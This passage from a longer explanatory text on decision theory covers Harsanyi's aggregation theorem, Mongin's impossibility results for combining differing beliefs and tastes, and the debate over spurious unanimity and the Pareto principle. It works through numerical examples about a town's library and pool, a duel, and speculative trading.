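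Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. A society that gave Bob a weight of –1 would still be indifferent whenever both residents were. The *strict Pareto principle* excludes this by requiring society to prefer one option to another if somebody does and everyone else agrees or is indifferent. Even then, more than one set of weights may fit society's preferences, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. If Ann and Bob had the same utility function, for example, only the total of their weights would matter.

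### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi thought his theorem strongly supported utilitarianism, the doctrine that society should maximise the sum of people's welfare. Amartya Sen and other economists disagreed. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) describe two of the objections in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*.

The first concerns the weights. The theorem applies to one list of preferences at a time, so society could give Ann twice Bob's weight now and half his weight if either of them acquired new tastes. Classical utilitarians do not let the weights change in this way.

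The second objection is that a utility function for lotteries describes a person's attitude to risk, which may not match their welfare. Ann's utility of 0.6 for the community centre means that she is indifferent between the centre and a 60% chance of the library, but the centre may not do her 60% as much good as the library. If we cubed the expected utility of every lottery, the lotteries would stay in the same order, so the new numbers would represent the same preferences. The centre would then score only 0.216. If the cubes were the true measure of Ann's welfare, Harsanyi's formula would not be adding up welfare.

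Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato reply that this argument shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare. Theorists have since proposed additional axioms under which the utilities do measure it. Mongin also proved versions of the theorem in which the weights stay the same for every list of preferences.

Harsanyi had another argument, in which an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being each member of society. This argument gives everyone's utility equal weight. The observer must compare living with Ann's tastes to living with Bob's, and critics doubt that anyone can do this.

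Both sides of the dispute accept that society can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, but they disagree about what the resulting sum means. When people's beliefs differ, it is no longer clear that society can satisfy those assumptions.

### Ann and Bob disagree about interest rates

Suppose the town's plans depend on event E, that interest rates fall next year. Ann gives E a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. To satisfy Savage's postulates, society needs its own probability for E.

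Suppose Ann, Bob and society all regard a ten-sided die as fair, and consider four acts. Each yields nothing if its condition is not met.

| Act | Ann's SEU | Bob's SEU |
|---|---|---|
| Library if interest rates fall | 0.8 | 0 |
| Library if the die shows 1 to 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pool if interest rates fall | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pool if the die shows 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ann is indifferent between the two library acts because she thinks they have the same chance of success, and Bob is indifferent because he doesn't care about the library. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. If society's utility depends on whether the town gets a library, society must therefore give E a probability of 0.8.

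The same reasoning applies to the pool. Bob thinks the two pool acts are equally likely to succeed, and Ann does not care about either. If society cares whether the town gets a pool, it must give E a probability of 0.3.

Society has only one probability for E, so it must be indifferent either between the library and nothing, which ignores Ann, or between the pool and nothing, which ignores Bob.

A compromise probability of 0.55 would violate Pareto indifference in two cases. Society would prefer to make the library depend on the die rather than on interest rates, and the pool depend on interest rates rather than on the die, but both residents are indifferent in each case.

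The example uses a die only for convenience. Savage's postulates make every person's probabilities divisible without limit, so there are always events to which Ann, Bob and society all give a probability of 0.8, and others to which they all give 0.3. The size of the difference between Ann's and Bob's beliefs doesn't matter either. If Ann's probability were 0.80 and Bob's 0.79, society would still have to ignore one of them.

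### The general derivation

The example uses outcomes that matter to only one person. Such outcomes are rare in real life, but a more general argument shows that the conclusion does not depend on them.

The first step is to extend Harsanyi's formula from lotteries to acts. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where acts yield lotteries that people can mix, Harsanyi's proof carries over with little change. In Savage's framework there are no ready-made lotteries. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, had to construct the mixtures, using the divisibility of events that P6 provides. One can divide any event into two parts that Ann, Bob and society all consider equally likely, then follow one act on the first part and another act on the second. In both frameworks, Pareto indifference implies that for every act f

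U₀(f) = c₁U₁(f) + c₂U₂(f) + b,

where each U is now a subjective expected utility, calculated with that person's own probabilities.

Take any two outcomes x and y. Let Δu₁ be the amount by which Ann's utility for x exceeds her utility for y, and define Δu₂ for Bob and Δu₀ for society in the same way. Applying the formula to the two constant acts gives

Δu₀ = c₁Δu₁ + c₂Δu₂.

Now compare the act that yields x if E occurs and y otherwise with the act that always yields y. The first is better for Ann by p₁(E)Δu₁, where p₁(E) is her probability of E, and similarly for Bob and society. The formula therefore gives

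p₀(E)Δu₀ = c₁p₁(E)Δu₁ + c₂p₂(E)Δu₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting terms, we get

c₁(p₀(E) – p₁(E))Δu₁ + c₂(p₀(E) – p₂(E))Δu₂ = 0.

This equation must hold for every event and every pair of outcomes. Society can choose its probabilities and the two weights, but there are usually far too many equations for any choice to satisfy them all.

**Different tastes.** When we compare the library with nothing, Δu₁ = 1 and Δu₂ = 0, so c₁(p₀(E) – p₁(E)) = 0. Comparing the pool with nothing gives c₂(p₀(E) – p₂(E)) = 0. Each resident therefore either has a weight of zero or agrees with society about every event. Ann and Bob disagree about E, so at least one of them has a weight of zero.

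We only need two pairs of outcomes for which the residents' utility differences are in different proportions. Suppose the differences are 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob in one comparison, and 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob in another. If A and B are the expressions that multiply Δu₁ and Δu₂, then 2A + B = 0 and A + 2B = 0, so A and B are both zero.

**Identical tastes.** If Ann and Bob have the same utility function, Δu₁ and Δu₂ are equal and cancel out of the equation, leaving

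p₀(E) = (c₁p₁(E) + c₂p₂(E)) / (c₁ + c₂).

Society's probability is a weighted average of the individual probabilities, a rule known as *linear pooling*. With equal weights, society's probability in this example would be 0.55. People who want the same things can therefore compromise on their beliefs.

If the beliefs p₁ and p₂ are identical, society satisfies every equation by adopting the shared belief. The weights can then take any positive values, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

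**Opposite tastes.** There is also an odd exception. Suppose Ann wants a bypass exactly as much as Bob wants to prevent it, so that every utility difference for Bob is the negative of Ann's. The equation then gives

p₀(E) = (c₁p₁(E) – c₂p₂(E)) / (c₁ – c₂).

If Ann's weight is 2, Bob's is 1, and their probabilities for some event are 0.5 and 0.4, society's is 0.6. This satisfies even the strict Pareto principle, provided that the formula gives every event a probability between 0 and 1. But it is an unattractive compromise, since society thinks the event more likely than either resident does. The two-person theorem in Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* rules out this case by requiring that neither person's utility function be a rescaled version of the other's, by either a positive or a negative factor. The shorter statement in Mongin and Pivato's survey excludes only positive factors,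 so the bypass example is a counterexample to it.

### What Mongin proved for larger groups

With more than two people, the equation has one term for each person:

Σ cᵢ(p₀(E) – pᵢ(E))Δuᵢ = 0.

The terms might now cancel in complicated ways. Mongin's theorems use two conditions to prevent this. People's beliefs are *linearly independent* if no one's probability measure is a weighted sum of the others', where the weights can be negative. Their utilities are *affinely independent* if no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, explains the condition on utilities more intuitively. If the set of outcomes is sufficiently rich, the condition means that each person strictly prefers some outcome to another while everyone else is indifferent between the two, as with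 Ann's preference between the library and nothing.

Mongin assumes that society and each individual satisfy the postulates for subjective expected utility. The following table gives his results. For the last column, he also assumes that there are two outcomes that everyone ranks in the same strict order, and he uses *strong Pareto*, which combines Pareto indifference with the strict Pareto principle.

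| Condition | Pareto indifference | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities are independent | Society has one person's beliefs | Impossible unless everyone has the same beliefs |
| Beliefs are independent | Society has one person's utility function, or its reverse | Impossible unless everyone has the same tastes |
| Both are independent | Society has one person's preferences, or their reverse | Impossible |

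In the reverse cases, society's preferences are always the opposite of one particular person's. Mongin shows that these cases are impossible if society must also prefer an act whenever everyone strictly prefers it.

Strong Pareto rules out even dictatorship. If society followed Ann's preferences, it would be indifferent between the pool and nothing. But Bob prefers the pool and Ann is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires society to prefer the pool.

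When utilities are independent, everyone with a non-zero weight must have the same beliefs as society. If 99 people out of 100 share a belief, society can adopt it and add up their utility functions, but it must give the hundredth person zero weight. If all 100 beliefs differ, only one person can have a non-zero weight. When beliefs are independent, everyone with a non-zero weight must have either society's tastes or exactly the opposite ones.

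These theorems concern one fixed list of preferences. They also apply when the "society" is one person who relies on others' advice. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, an insurer asks a panel of experts to rank insurance policies and wants to combine their rankings into one. If the experts differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, an insurer who wants to respect their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility has to follow a single expert.

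Mongin also found that compromises may exist when the independence conditions fail. Suppose, for example, that the town can open only the library, the pool or nothing. Ann and Bob have the same tastes as before but new beliefs, and a third resident, Carol, likes the library and the pool equally.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the library | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility of the pool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
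| Probability that interest rates fall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | |

The act that yields the library if interest rates fall has an expected utility of 0.9 for Ann, 0 for Bob and 0.5 for Carol. The weighted sum is 1.4, which equals society's probability of 0.7 times its utility of 2. For the corresponding act that yields the pool, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1, which equals 0.7 × 3. Society has a single belief and a single utility function, and it satisfies strong Pareto, although no two residents have the same beliefs or tastes.

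The example works because Carol's utility function is the sum of Ann's and Bob's, so Ann is never the only one who cares which of two outcomes occurs. Bob's probability for every event must also equal three-quarters of Ann's plus one-quarter of Carol's, as it does here.

A change in one resident's beliefs can rule out this kind of compromise. If Carol's probability were 0.85, which is between Ann's and Bob's, instead of 0.5, the town would have to copy one resident. Even when a compromise exists, the town cannot choose the weights on ethical grounds alone, because they depend on the residents' beliefs. To use a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would have to give Ann, Bob and Carol weights in the ratio 2 to 3 to 6. Equal weights would not work with any probability.

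The independence conditions are demanding for a large group, however. If there are only four outcomes, at most three people can have affinely independent utilities, so a town of a thousand residents must fail that condition. Whether the town can compromise then depends on its residents' beliefs. If these are linearly independent, everyone who counts must still have the same tastes as society or the opposite ones.

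### Averaging beliefs and values separately

An earlier theorem concerns procedures for combining opinions. It seems natural for a group to settle what it believes by consulting its members' beliefs, settle what it wants by consulting their values, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures of this kind. They made the following assumptions:

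1. The group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all the members have the same belief, the group adopts it.
4. The procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, so the group does not choose an act if another available act is better for some members and worse for none.

They proved that the procedure for combining beliefs must then be dictatorial. One person's belief always becomes the group's belief.

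The earlier sea-wall example separately averaged the chances residents gave to a storm surge and their utilities for life behind the wall. With only two acts available, this procedure could never overrule a unanimous town. Each resident preferred to build exactly when their percentage chance of a surge plus their utility for the wall came to more than 100. If every resident's sum is above 100, the sum of the averages is too.

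Averaging can go wrong with other acts. Suppose Ann and Bob, with their original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 that interest rates will fall, must choose between the community centre and a plan to open the library if rates fall and the pool if they do not. The plan is worth 0.8 to Ann, who expects to get her library, and 0.7 to Bob, who expects to get his pool. The community centre is worth only 0.6 to each, so they both prefer the plan.

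A group that averaged the residents' utilities would value the library and the pool at 0.5 each and the community centre at 0.6, so it would choose the centre, against both residents' wishes. Averaging their beliefs in some other way would not help, because the plan is worth 0.5 whatever probability the group gives to a fall in interest rates.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem requires a procedure that works for every possible list of beliefs and values, whereas Mongin's examines one list at a time. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume from the start that the group combines beliefs separately from values. Mongin assumes only that society has SEU preferences, and then works out how its belief and utility must be related to those of its members. His result therefore also applies to a society whose belief depends on its members' values.

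### Which postulates clash with the Pareto principle

A society can satisfy strong Pareto by ranking acts by the sum of its members' subjective expected utilities, but the resulting preferences must violate at least one of Savage's postulates. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that P3 and P4 are each incompatible with strong Pareto. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, adds that each conflict arises only for some lists of individual preferences.

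The next table uses Ann and Bob's original beliefs to show how this happens. It gives how much each outcome contributes to the total when it occurs in each of the two events. For example, the library contributes 0.8 if interest rates fall, because Ann gives this event a probability of 0.8 and Bob does not care about the library.

| | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates fall | 0.8 | 0.3 |
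| Interest rates do not fall | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total for the constant act | 1 | 1 |

If society had a single belief and a state-independent utility function, each row would contain the same two utilities multiplied by the probability of that event. Both rows would then have the same ratio, but one has a ratio of 8 to 3 and the other 2 to 7.

Society violates P3 because its ranking of outcomes depends on the event. It is indifferent between the library and the pool overall, but prefers the library given that interest rates fall and the pool given that they do not.

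Society's preference violates P4 because its choice between two bets depends on the prize. If the prize is the library, society would rather bet that interest rates will fall, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. If the prize is the pool, it would rather bet that they will not, because 0.7 is more than 0.3.

This society also violates P7. The conditional plan is worth 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while the library and the pool are each worth 1 as constant acts. Society therefore prefers the plan to getting the library for certain, although the library is at least as good as any outcome the plan might yield. Dropping P3 alone would not help, since the other postulates imply it.

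The total does satisfy P1 and P2, because society adds up one number for each state. Society's utility is therefore state-dependent. Chambers and Hayashi prove a representation theorem for such societies. In Sprumont's summary, if society's preferences have a state-dependent expected utility form and satisfy Pareto indifference, its utility for acts is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

This solution has a price. Once utility can vary freely with the state, society's ranking of acts no longer determines its probabilities.

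In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin asked whether society could have both a state-dependent utility and a definite belief. Using Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method of imaginary choices, he applied the Pareto conditions to these choices as well as the real ones and found a weaker form of the impossibility. If people's utilities are affinely independent in every state in some event, society must take its relative probabilities for those states from one person. Under the strict Pareto principle, everyone must agree on these relative probabilities.

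The event need not include every state. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers, one adventurous and one quiet. Their tastes conflict in good weather, but in bad weather both are indifferent between all the activities on offer. Their disagreement about the chance of bad weather then need not cause trouble. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility makes the problem more local but does not remove it.

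Giving up expected utility does not easily solve the problem either, because similar impossibility theorems hold for many other kinds of preference (Pivato and Tchouante 2024, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*).

### Ex ante and ex post evaluation

Welfare economists encountered the problem before Mongin found its general form. They asked whether society should judge an act by people's expectations before the state is known (*ex ante*) or by how people fare once it is known (*ex post*). Mongin and Pivato trace this work to a 1973 article by Starr and to Hammond's *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (1981). These economists assumed that outcomes are bundles of goods and that people's utilities increase smoothly with consumption, but Mongin's theorem requires neither assumption.

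Ex ante and ex post evaluation perform the same calculations in a different order. In an ex ante evaluation, each person first averages their utilities over the states using their own probabilities, and society then combines the results. In an ex post evaluation, society first combines everyone's utilities within each state, and then averages over the states using a single social probability. The order matters only when people have different probabilities.

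Consider again the choice between the community centre and the conditional plan, with equal weights for Ann and Bob.

| Act | Total utility if rates fall | Total utility if they do not | Ann's SEU | Bob's SEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library if rates fall, pool if not | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Community centre | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The plan is better ex ante, because its expected utilities add up to 1.5 and those of the centre to 1.2. The centre is better ex post, whatever probabilities society uses, because it produces a higher total in both states. The extra 0.5 in the plan's ex ante total comes entirely from Ann and Bob's disagreement about interest rates. If they both assigned probability q to a fall in rates, the plan would be worth q to Ann and 1 – q to Bob. The total would be 1, as it is ex post, and both methods would favour the centre.

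Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe the problem as a conflict between Pareto dominance, which favours an act that is better for every person, and statewise dominance, which favours an act that is better in every state. A society that gives Ann and Bob equal weight cannot follow both principles here, because the plan is better for each resident and the centre is better in each state.

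Mongin and Pivato use the same distinction to interpret the impossibility theorem. The ex ante criterion requires individuals to maximise expected utility and society to satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle. The ex post criterion requires society to maximise expected utility and to satisfy a Pareto principle for outcomes, which means respecting unanimous preferences between outcomes in each state. If society maximises expected utility and satisfies the ex ante principle, it also satisfies the principle for outcomes, because outcomes correspond to constant acts. The theorem's assumptions therefore imply both criteria, and the theorem shows that the two are incompatible when beliefs and tastes are sufficiently diverse.

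The difference also affects what society will choose later. Suppose the town adopts the conditional plan and interest rates then fall. The plan now requires a library, which would provide a total utility of 1, but a community centre would provide 1.2. If the town still weights its residents equally and can change course, it will abandon the plan that both residents preferred. The same would happen if interest rates did not fall. Hammond later used consistency over time to defend the ex post criterion.

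The ex post approach requires more information than the ex ante Pareto principle, which uses only people's rankings of the acts. To evaluate acts ex post, society must know people's utilities for the outcomes and form its own probabilities. Mongin points out that the insurer who knows only the experts' rankings cannot do this without first separating their beliefs from their tastes. People's choices among acts may not be enough to separate the two, as the husband's bets on his wife's operation showed.

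Sprumont divides the possible responses into two groups. The "Savage approach" still requires society to maximise expected utility but gives up the full Pareto principle. The "Pareto approach" keeps the principle and allows social preferences to violate Savage's postulates.

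## Whether unanimous preference should bind society

Because of the impossibility theorem, a society with diverse beliefs and tastes must usually give up either Savage's postulates or the ex ante Pareto principle. The principle seems hard to reject, because nobody objects to an act that everyone prefers. Its critics answer that people sometimes agree on an act only because they disagree about both what will happen and what they want to happen.

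### A duel and a vote

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die.

| Outcome | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

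Each man gets a utility of 0 from staying at home. If he gives himself a probability p of winning, his expected utility from the duel is p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he prefers to fight if p is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so they both prefer the duel.

No single probability would make both men want to fight. If q is the probability that the first man wins, he wants to fight only if q is above five-sixths, and his opponent only if q is below one-sixth. The next table shows the duel's value to both men, calculated using one man's belief at a time.

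| | First man's SEU | Second man's SEU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the first man's belief | 0.10 | −4.10 | −4 |
| Using the second man's belief | −4.10 | 0.10 | −4 |

Each man thinks the duel is slightly good for himself and disastrous for his opponent. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so the expected total is −4 whatever the probabilities. Adding the utilities assumes that the two men's scales are comparable, but even with unequal weights, the duel is worse than no duel in both states as long as each man's weight is less than five times the other's.

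The ex ante Pareto principle nevertheless requires society to prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, though not that society should stop it, since the men agree only because their differences in taste and belief "cancel out".

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which some voters want to approve an amendment, others want to reject it, and each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both groups would support requiring a two-thirds majority to pass the amendment, because each expects that rule to produce the result it wants.

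Suppose the alternative is a fair coin toss, and every voter gives a utility of 1 to their preferred result and 0 to the other. If all voters assigned the same probability q to the amendment passing under the two-thirds rule, the amendment's supporters would prefer the rule to the coin only if q were above one-half, and its opponents only if q were below one-half. As with the duel, no shared belief could lead both sides to prefer the rule. Their agreement isn't a good reason for a two-thirds rule, though there may be others, such as protecting a constitution from hasty changes.

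### Agreement without shared reasons

*Spurious unanimity* occurs when people agree on an act because their differences in beliefs offset their differences in utilities. Mongin (2015) named it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. The paper influenced other theorists for almost two decades before it appeared in a 2016 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*.

Mongin gives a general recipe. Take two outcomes, c and c′, that two people rank in opposite orders, and an event E that one of them thinks is more likely than not and the other thinks is less likely than not. Compare the act that yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise with the act that does the reverse. For each person, the first act is better by

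(P(E) − P(not E)) × (u(c) − u(c′)).

Both factors are positive for one person and negative for the other, so their product is positive for each. For example, Ann and Bob plan to open the library if interest rates fall and the pool if they do not. This plan's advantage over the reverse is (0.8 − 0.2) × (1 − 0) = 0.6 for Ann and (0.3 − 0.7) × (0 − 1) = 0.4 for Bob.

Ann and Bob do not have to disagree much. If Ann's probability that rates fall were 80% and Bob's 79%, both would think a fall more likely than not. But if someone also drew one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, Ann's probability that rates fall and the ticket is 63 or lower would be 50.4%, and Bob's about 49.8%. These are on opposite sides of 50%, so the recipe works again. Mongin points out that under Savage's postulates any difference in beliefs leads to such events. When tastes conflict, there are therefore infinitely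 many cases of spurious unanimity.

He counts any unanimous preference as spurious if people hold it for conflicting reasons, which includes milder cases than the duel. For example, Anna and David both wanted the sea wall, although they disagreed about the chance of a surge and about life behind the wall. Unlike the duellists, they could still agree if they shared a belief, since both would build at any surge probability above 60%. But at Anna's estimate of 30%, only she would build.

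Unanimity can be spurious even when everyone is rational. Mongin assumes that people satisfy Savage's postulates and can explain their preferences. Their unanimity is spurious because their reasons differ, even if each person's reasons are good. If a whole town wanted a sea wall because its only storm forecast contained a printing error, the town would be mistaken, but its unanimity would not be spurious because everyone had the same reason. The Pareto principle does not apply when people all vote for a candidate for tactical reasons but some of them like that candidate least, because their preferences are not unanimous.

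*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the problem to people who regard a set of probabilities as plausible instead of settling on one. Spurious unanimity can arise even when they all accept the same set.

Agreement in belief can also mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which they know 10% of the balls are white. Each sees only their own ball. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 90% chance that it is the only one, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even. The two people would have reached the same conclusion if they had heard each other's answers.

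### Mongin's argument

Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country whose neighbour is rapidly modernising and Westernising. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge between the two, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. One group considers the old way of life backward and expects the bridge to end it by bringing in foreign goods, people and techniques. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive, because they think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses and the bridge will only make life a little more convenient.

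Mongin concludes that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a case for the bridge. His argument concerns a *social observer*, who ranks options on society's behalf, and it has three premises:

1. The observer should have reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative.
2. People's preferences between the options are not in themselves a reason to do so.
3. The observer's reasons must come only from people's preferences between the options and their reasons for those preferences.

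It follows that the observer's reasons must come from the individuals' own reasons. Those reasons conflict in the bridge example, and the premises provide no way to decide between them. The observer is therefore not bound either to favour the bridge or to oppose it. Unlike the impossibility theorem, this argument doesn't assume that the observer maximises expected utility.

The demand for reasons is plausible if the observer's task is to judge whether the bridge would be good, but less plausible for an official whose job is to carry out the citizens' decisions. Mongin separates these two tasks. He thinks a unanimous decision gets its legitimacy from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions must originate with the people, and not from the Pareto principle. His argument therefore allows a government to build a bridge because everyone voted for it, without having to judge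 that the bridge is better than no bridge.

The premise that preferences are not reasons is more controversial, and it is where a defender of the Pareto principle can most easily resist the argument. Mongin notes that someone who prefers reading to exercise should not necessarily read more, and that a smoker may prefer to continue even though stopping would be better for him. He takes seriously the principle that society should choose what gives everyone more welfare, but denies that this means giving everyone what they prefer. His examples show that preference can be a poor guide to welfare, but not that it has no weight of its own. Someone who values autonomy could say that the smoker's preference is a reason to let him smoke, whatever it does to his health.

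The restriction on the sources of the observer's reasons expresses what Mongin calls individualism. Real governments are less restricted, since they can commission their own research on storms or trade. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, uses this difference to question Gilboa and colleagues' comparison of the duel with an example of Howard Raiffa's. In Raiffa's example, a decision-maker consults a panel of experts who all prefer one option, although their average probabilities and utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should follow the averages. Metschl points out that this decision-maker has no opinion apart from the experts', whereas society can form its own view of a duel. But allowing the observer to use outside evidence would not justify the Pareto principle, because that evidence might count against what everyone prefers.

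Conflicting reasons can leave an observer without a verdict even though both groups favor the bridge, because one group may be right about the facts and the other about what is valuable. One could object that the country should build the bridge whichever group is right, but this overlooks the mixed cases. If the bridge will destroy the old way of life and that way of life is precious, the country should not build it. Similarly, the duel is worth −4.10 if we combine one man's belief with the other's utilities.

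### Agreement when nothing is uncertain

Mongin argues that spurious unanimity also occurs when people agree on all the probabilities, or when nothing is uncertain. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" welcome the first consequence and regret the second, because they fear that the poor will demand more political influence once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" regret the first and welcome the second. In invented numbers:

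| | Traditions disappear | The poor gain convenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Both groups support the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement does not bind the observer, who must still decide whether each consequence is good or bad.

This extension is harder to accept than the original argument, because the bridge will give both groups exactly what they expect, whereas one of the duellists is certain to be disappointed. Metschl mentions a case from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist would both rather have public health insurance that excludes abortion than no public insurance at all. Many political compromises are like this. If agreement counted only when people shared their reasons, it would seem not to count in ordinary barter either, where each person wants what the other has.

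Mongin does not work out an example with agreed probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that a coin is fair, and both would rather toss it to choose between the library and the pool than get neither, though each hopes for a different result. Their shared preference seems to give society some reason to toss the coin.

Mongin also reports an objection to people who accept the Pareto principle for outcomes but reject it for acts. The outcomes in Savage's model are final only by definition, since their value usually depends on further uncertain events, as with Jones's convertible. If differing beliefs undermine agreement about acts, they may therefore undermine agreement about outcomes too. Mongin finds this powerful but does not develop it.

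### The case for respecting unanimity

Economists usually defend the Pareto principle by appealing to free choice. If two people choose to trade, we can infer that both prefer trading to not trading, so outsiders have no reason to interfere. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) call this one of the most basic insights of economic theory, but they argue against applying it to every trade.

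The defence is strongest when people know that they disagree. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) describes two investors who want to bet against each other. Both know that only their difference in beliefs makes the bet attractive, and nobody else bears any cost. He asks whether society should ever try to stop them. Calling their agreement spurious would tell them nothing new. Metschl likewise observes that people might insist on their unanimous choice even when they know that their beliefs and values are radically different.

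Rejecting a unanimous preference also seems an extreme form of paternalism. A government that forces one person to wear a seat belt can at least say that other citizens support the rule. If the town opens a community centre instead of adopting Ann and Bob's plan, it chooses an act that every resident considers worse for themselves, without knowing which of them is wrong about interest rates. The town's own forecast may be no better than theirs, and the residents will have to live with the result.

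Differing beliefs are a normal part of economic life. Gayer and colleagues consider the large volume of trade in financial markets convincing evidence of them. Duffie doubts that agencies enforcing a policy against trades that depend on such differences could reliably distinguish those trades from hedging, which reduces a risk that someone already faces, or from trades that help people acquire useful information. He also asks why a policy should single out beliefs among the things that affect a person's willingness to take risks.

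*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* turns the defence into a theorem about a regulator who can object to trades. The regulator must satisfy three conditions:

- *Unanimity.* The regulator does not object to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- *Merge-proofness of autarky.* If the regulator accepts several unrelated trades of this kind separately, the regulator also accepts them together.
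- *Independence of irrelevant trade.* If the regulator accepts two unrelated trades together, the regulator also accepts each of them alone.

The only policy that satisfies all three is to allow every trade. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist want to bet on whether the price of oil will rise or fall. The owner of an oil well shares the optimist's belief but wants insurance against a fall, and an airline shares the pessimist's belief but wants insurance against a rise. The regulator must let the optimist insure the well owner and the pessimist insure the airline, and must therefore accept both deals together. If the stakes match, all four would receive the same payments if the optimist instead bet with the pessimist and the well owner traded with the airline. By the last condition, the regulator must accept the optimist's bet with the pessimist even if the other two do not trade.

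That condition is open to doubt. The well owner and the airline reduce their risks when all four people trade, but nobody's risk falls when the optimist and the pessimist bet alone. A regulator who cares about reducing risk therefore has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Replies to the defence

One reply is that agreement based on differing beliefs is unlike agreement based on differing tastes. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two exchanges. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other the reverse, so they swap. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is two-thirds and the other one-third.

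The two exchanges are mathematically identical, and each raises both people's expected utility by a third. But the fruit swap does not require either person to be wrong, whereas the two probabilities for the price of oil cannot both be right. Under any shared probability, one person's expected gain from the bet would equal the other's expected loss. Gilboa and colleagues quote Aumann's remark that people can sensibly ask for expert advice on probabilities, but not on what their tastes should be.

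This reply depends on treating Savage's probabilities as beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues concede that if the probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of preferences, there is no difference between the bet and the fruit swap, so the problem of state-dependent utility matters here too. An observer who knows only that both duellists want to fight cannot tell whether they are overconfident. They might instead think their chances are even and care little about dying. If death had a utility of −0.5 instead of −5, a duel at even odds would be worth 0.25 to each of them, and both would want to fight without disagreeing about who will win. Knowing more of their preferences would settle the matter only if the observer assumed that their utilities do not vary with the state.

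The objection does not apply to much ordinary trade, because people with different beliefs can often agree for reasons that don't depend on the difference. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but will not risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but offers $1 million for half the profit. If the company succeeds, each gains $4.5 million, and if it fails, the investor loses the $1 million. An investor who cares only about expected profit will accept the deal at any chance above about 18%, and the founder gains from it at any chance above zero. They would therefore still agree if they shared either person's belief, or many others.

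Gayer and colleagues also question whether consent is enough. Suppose someone buys a ring for $100 because he believes it will let him see the future, and the seller thinks it is useless. Both want the trade, but by the seller's own beliefs she is profiting from the buyer's mistake. A father might tell a daughter about to make such a bet that, if she is right, she ought to warn the other person not to take it. This is a reason for the daughter to hesitate, but not necessarily for the state to stop her, and Duffie's investors each still want to bet after hearing the warning.

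Consent is weaker when someone bets with other people's savings. Gayer and colleagues think the case for restrictions is particularly strong for pension funds and similar institutions. If two pension funds make opposite bets on the stock market, the members of one will lose part of their retirement income, although none of them chose the bet.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when society can decline to endorse an agreement without forbidding it, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do with the duel. But a country cannot let each citizen decide whether it builds nuclear power plants or goes to war. In such cases, rejecting a unanimous preference means imposing an act that everyone considers worse for themselves.

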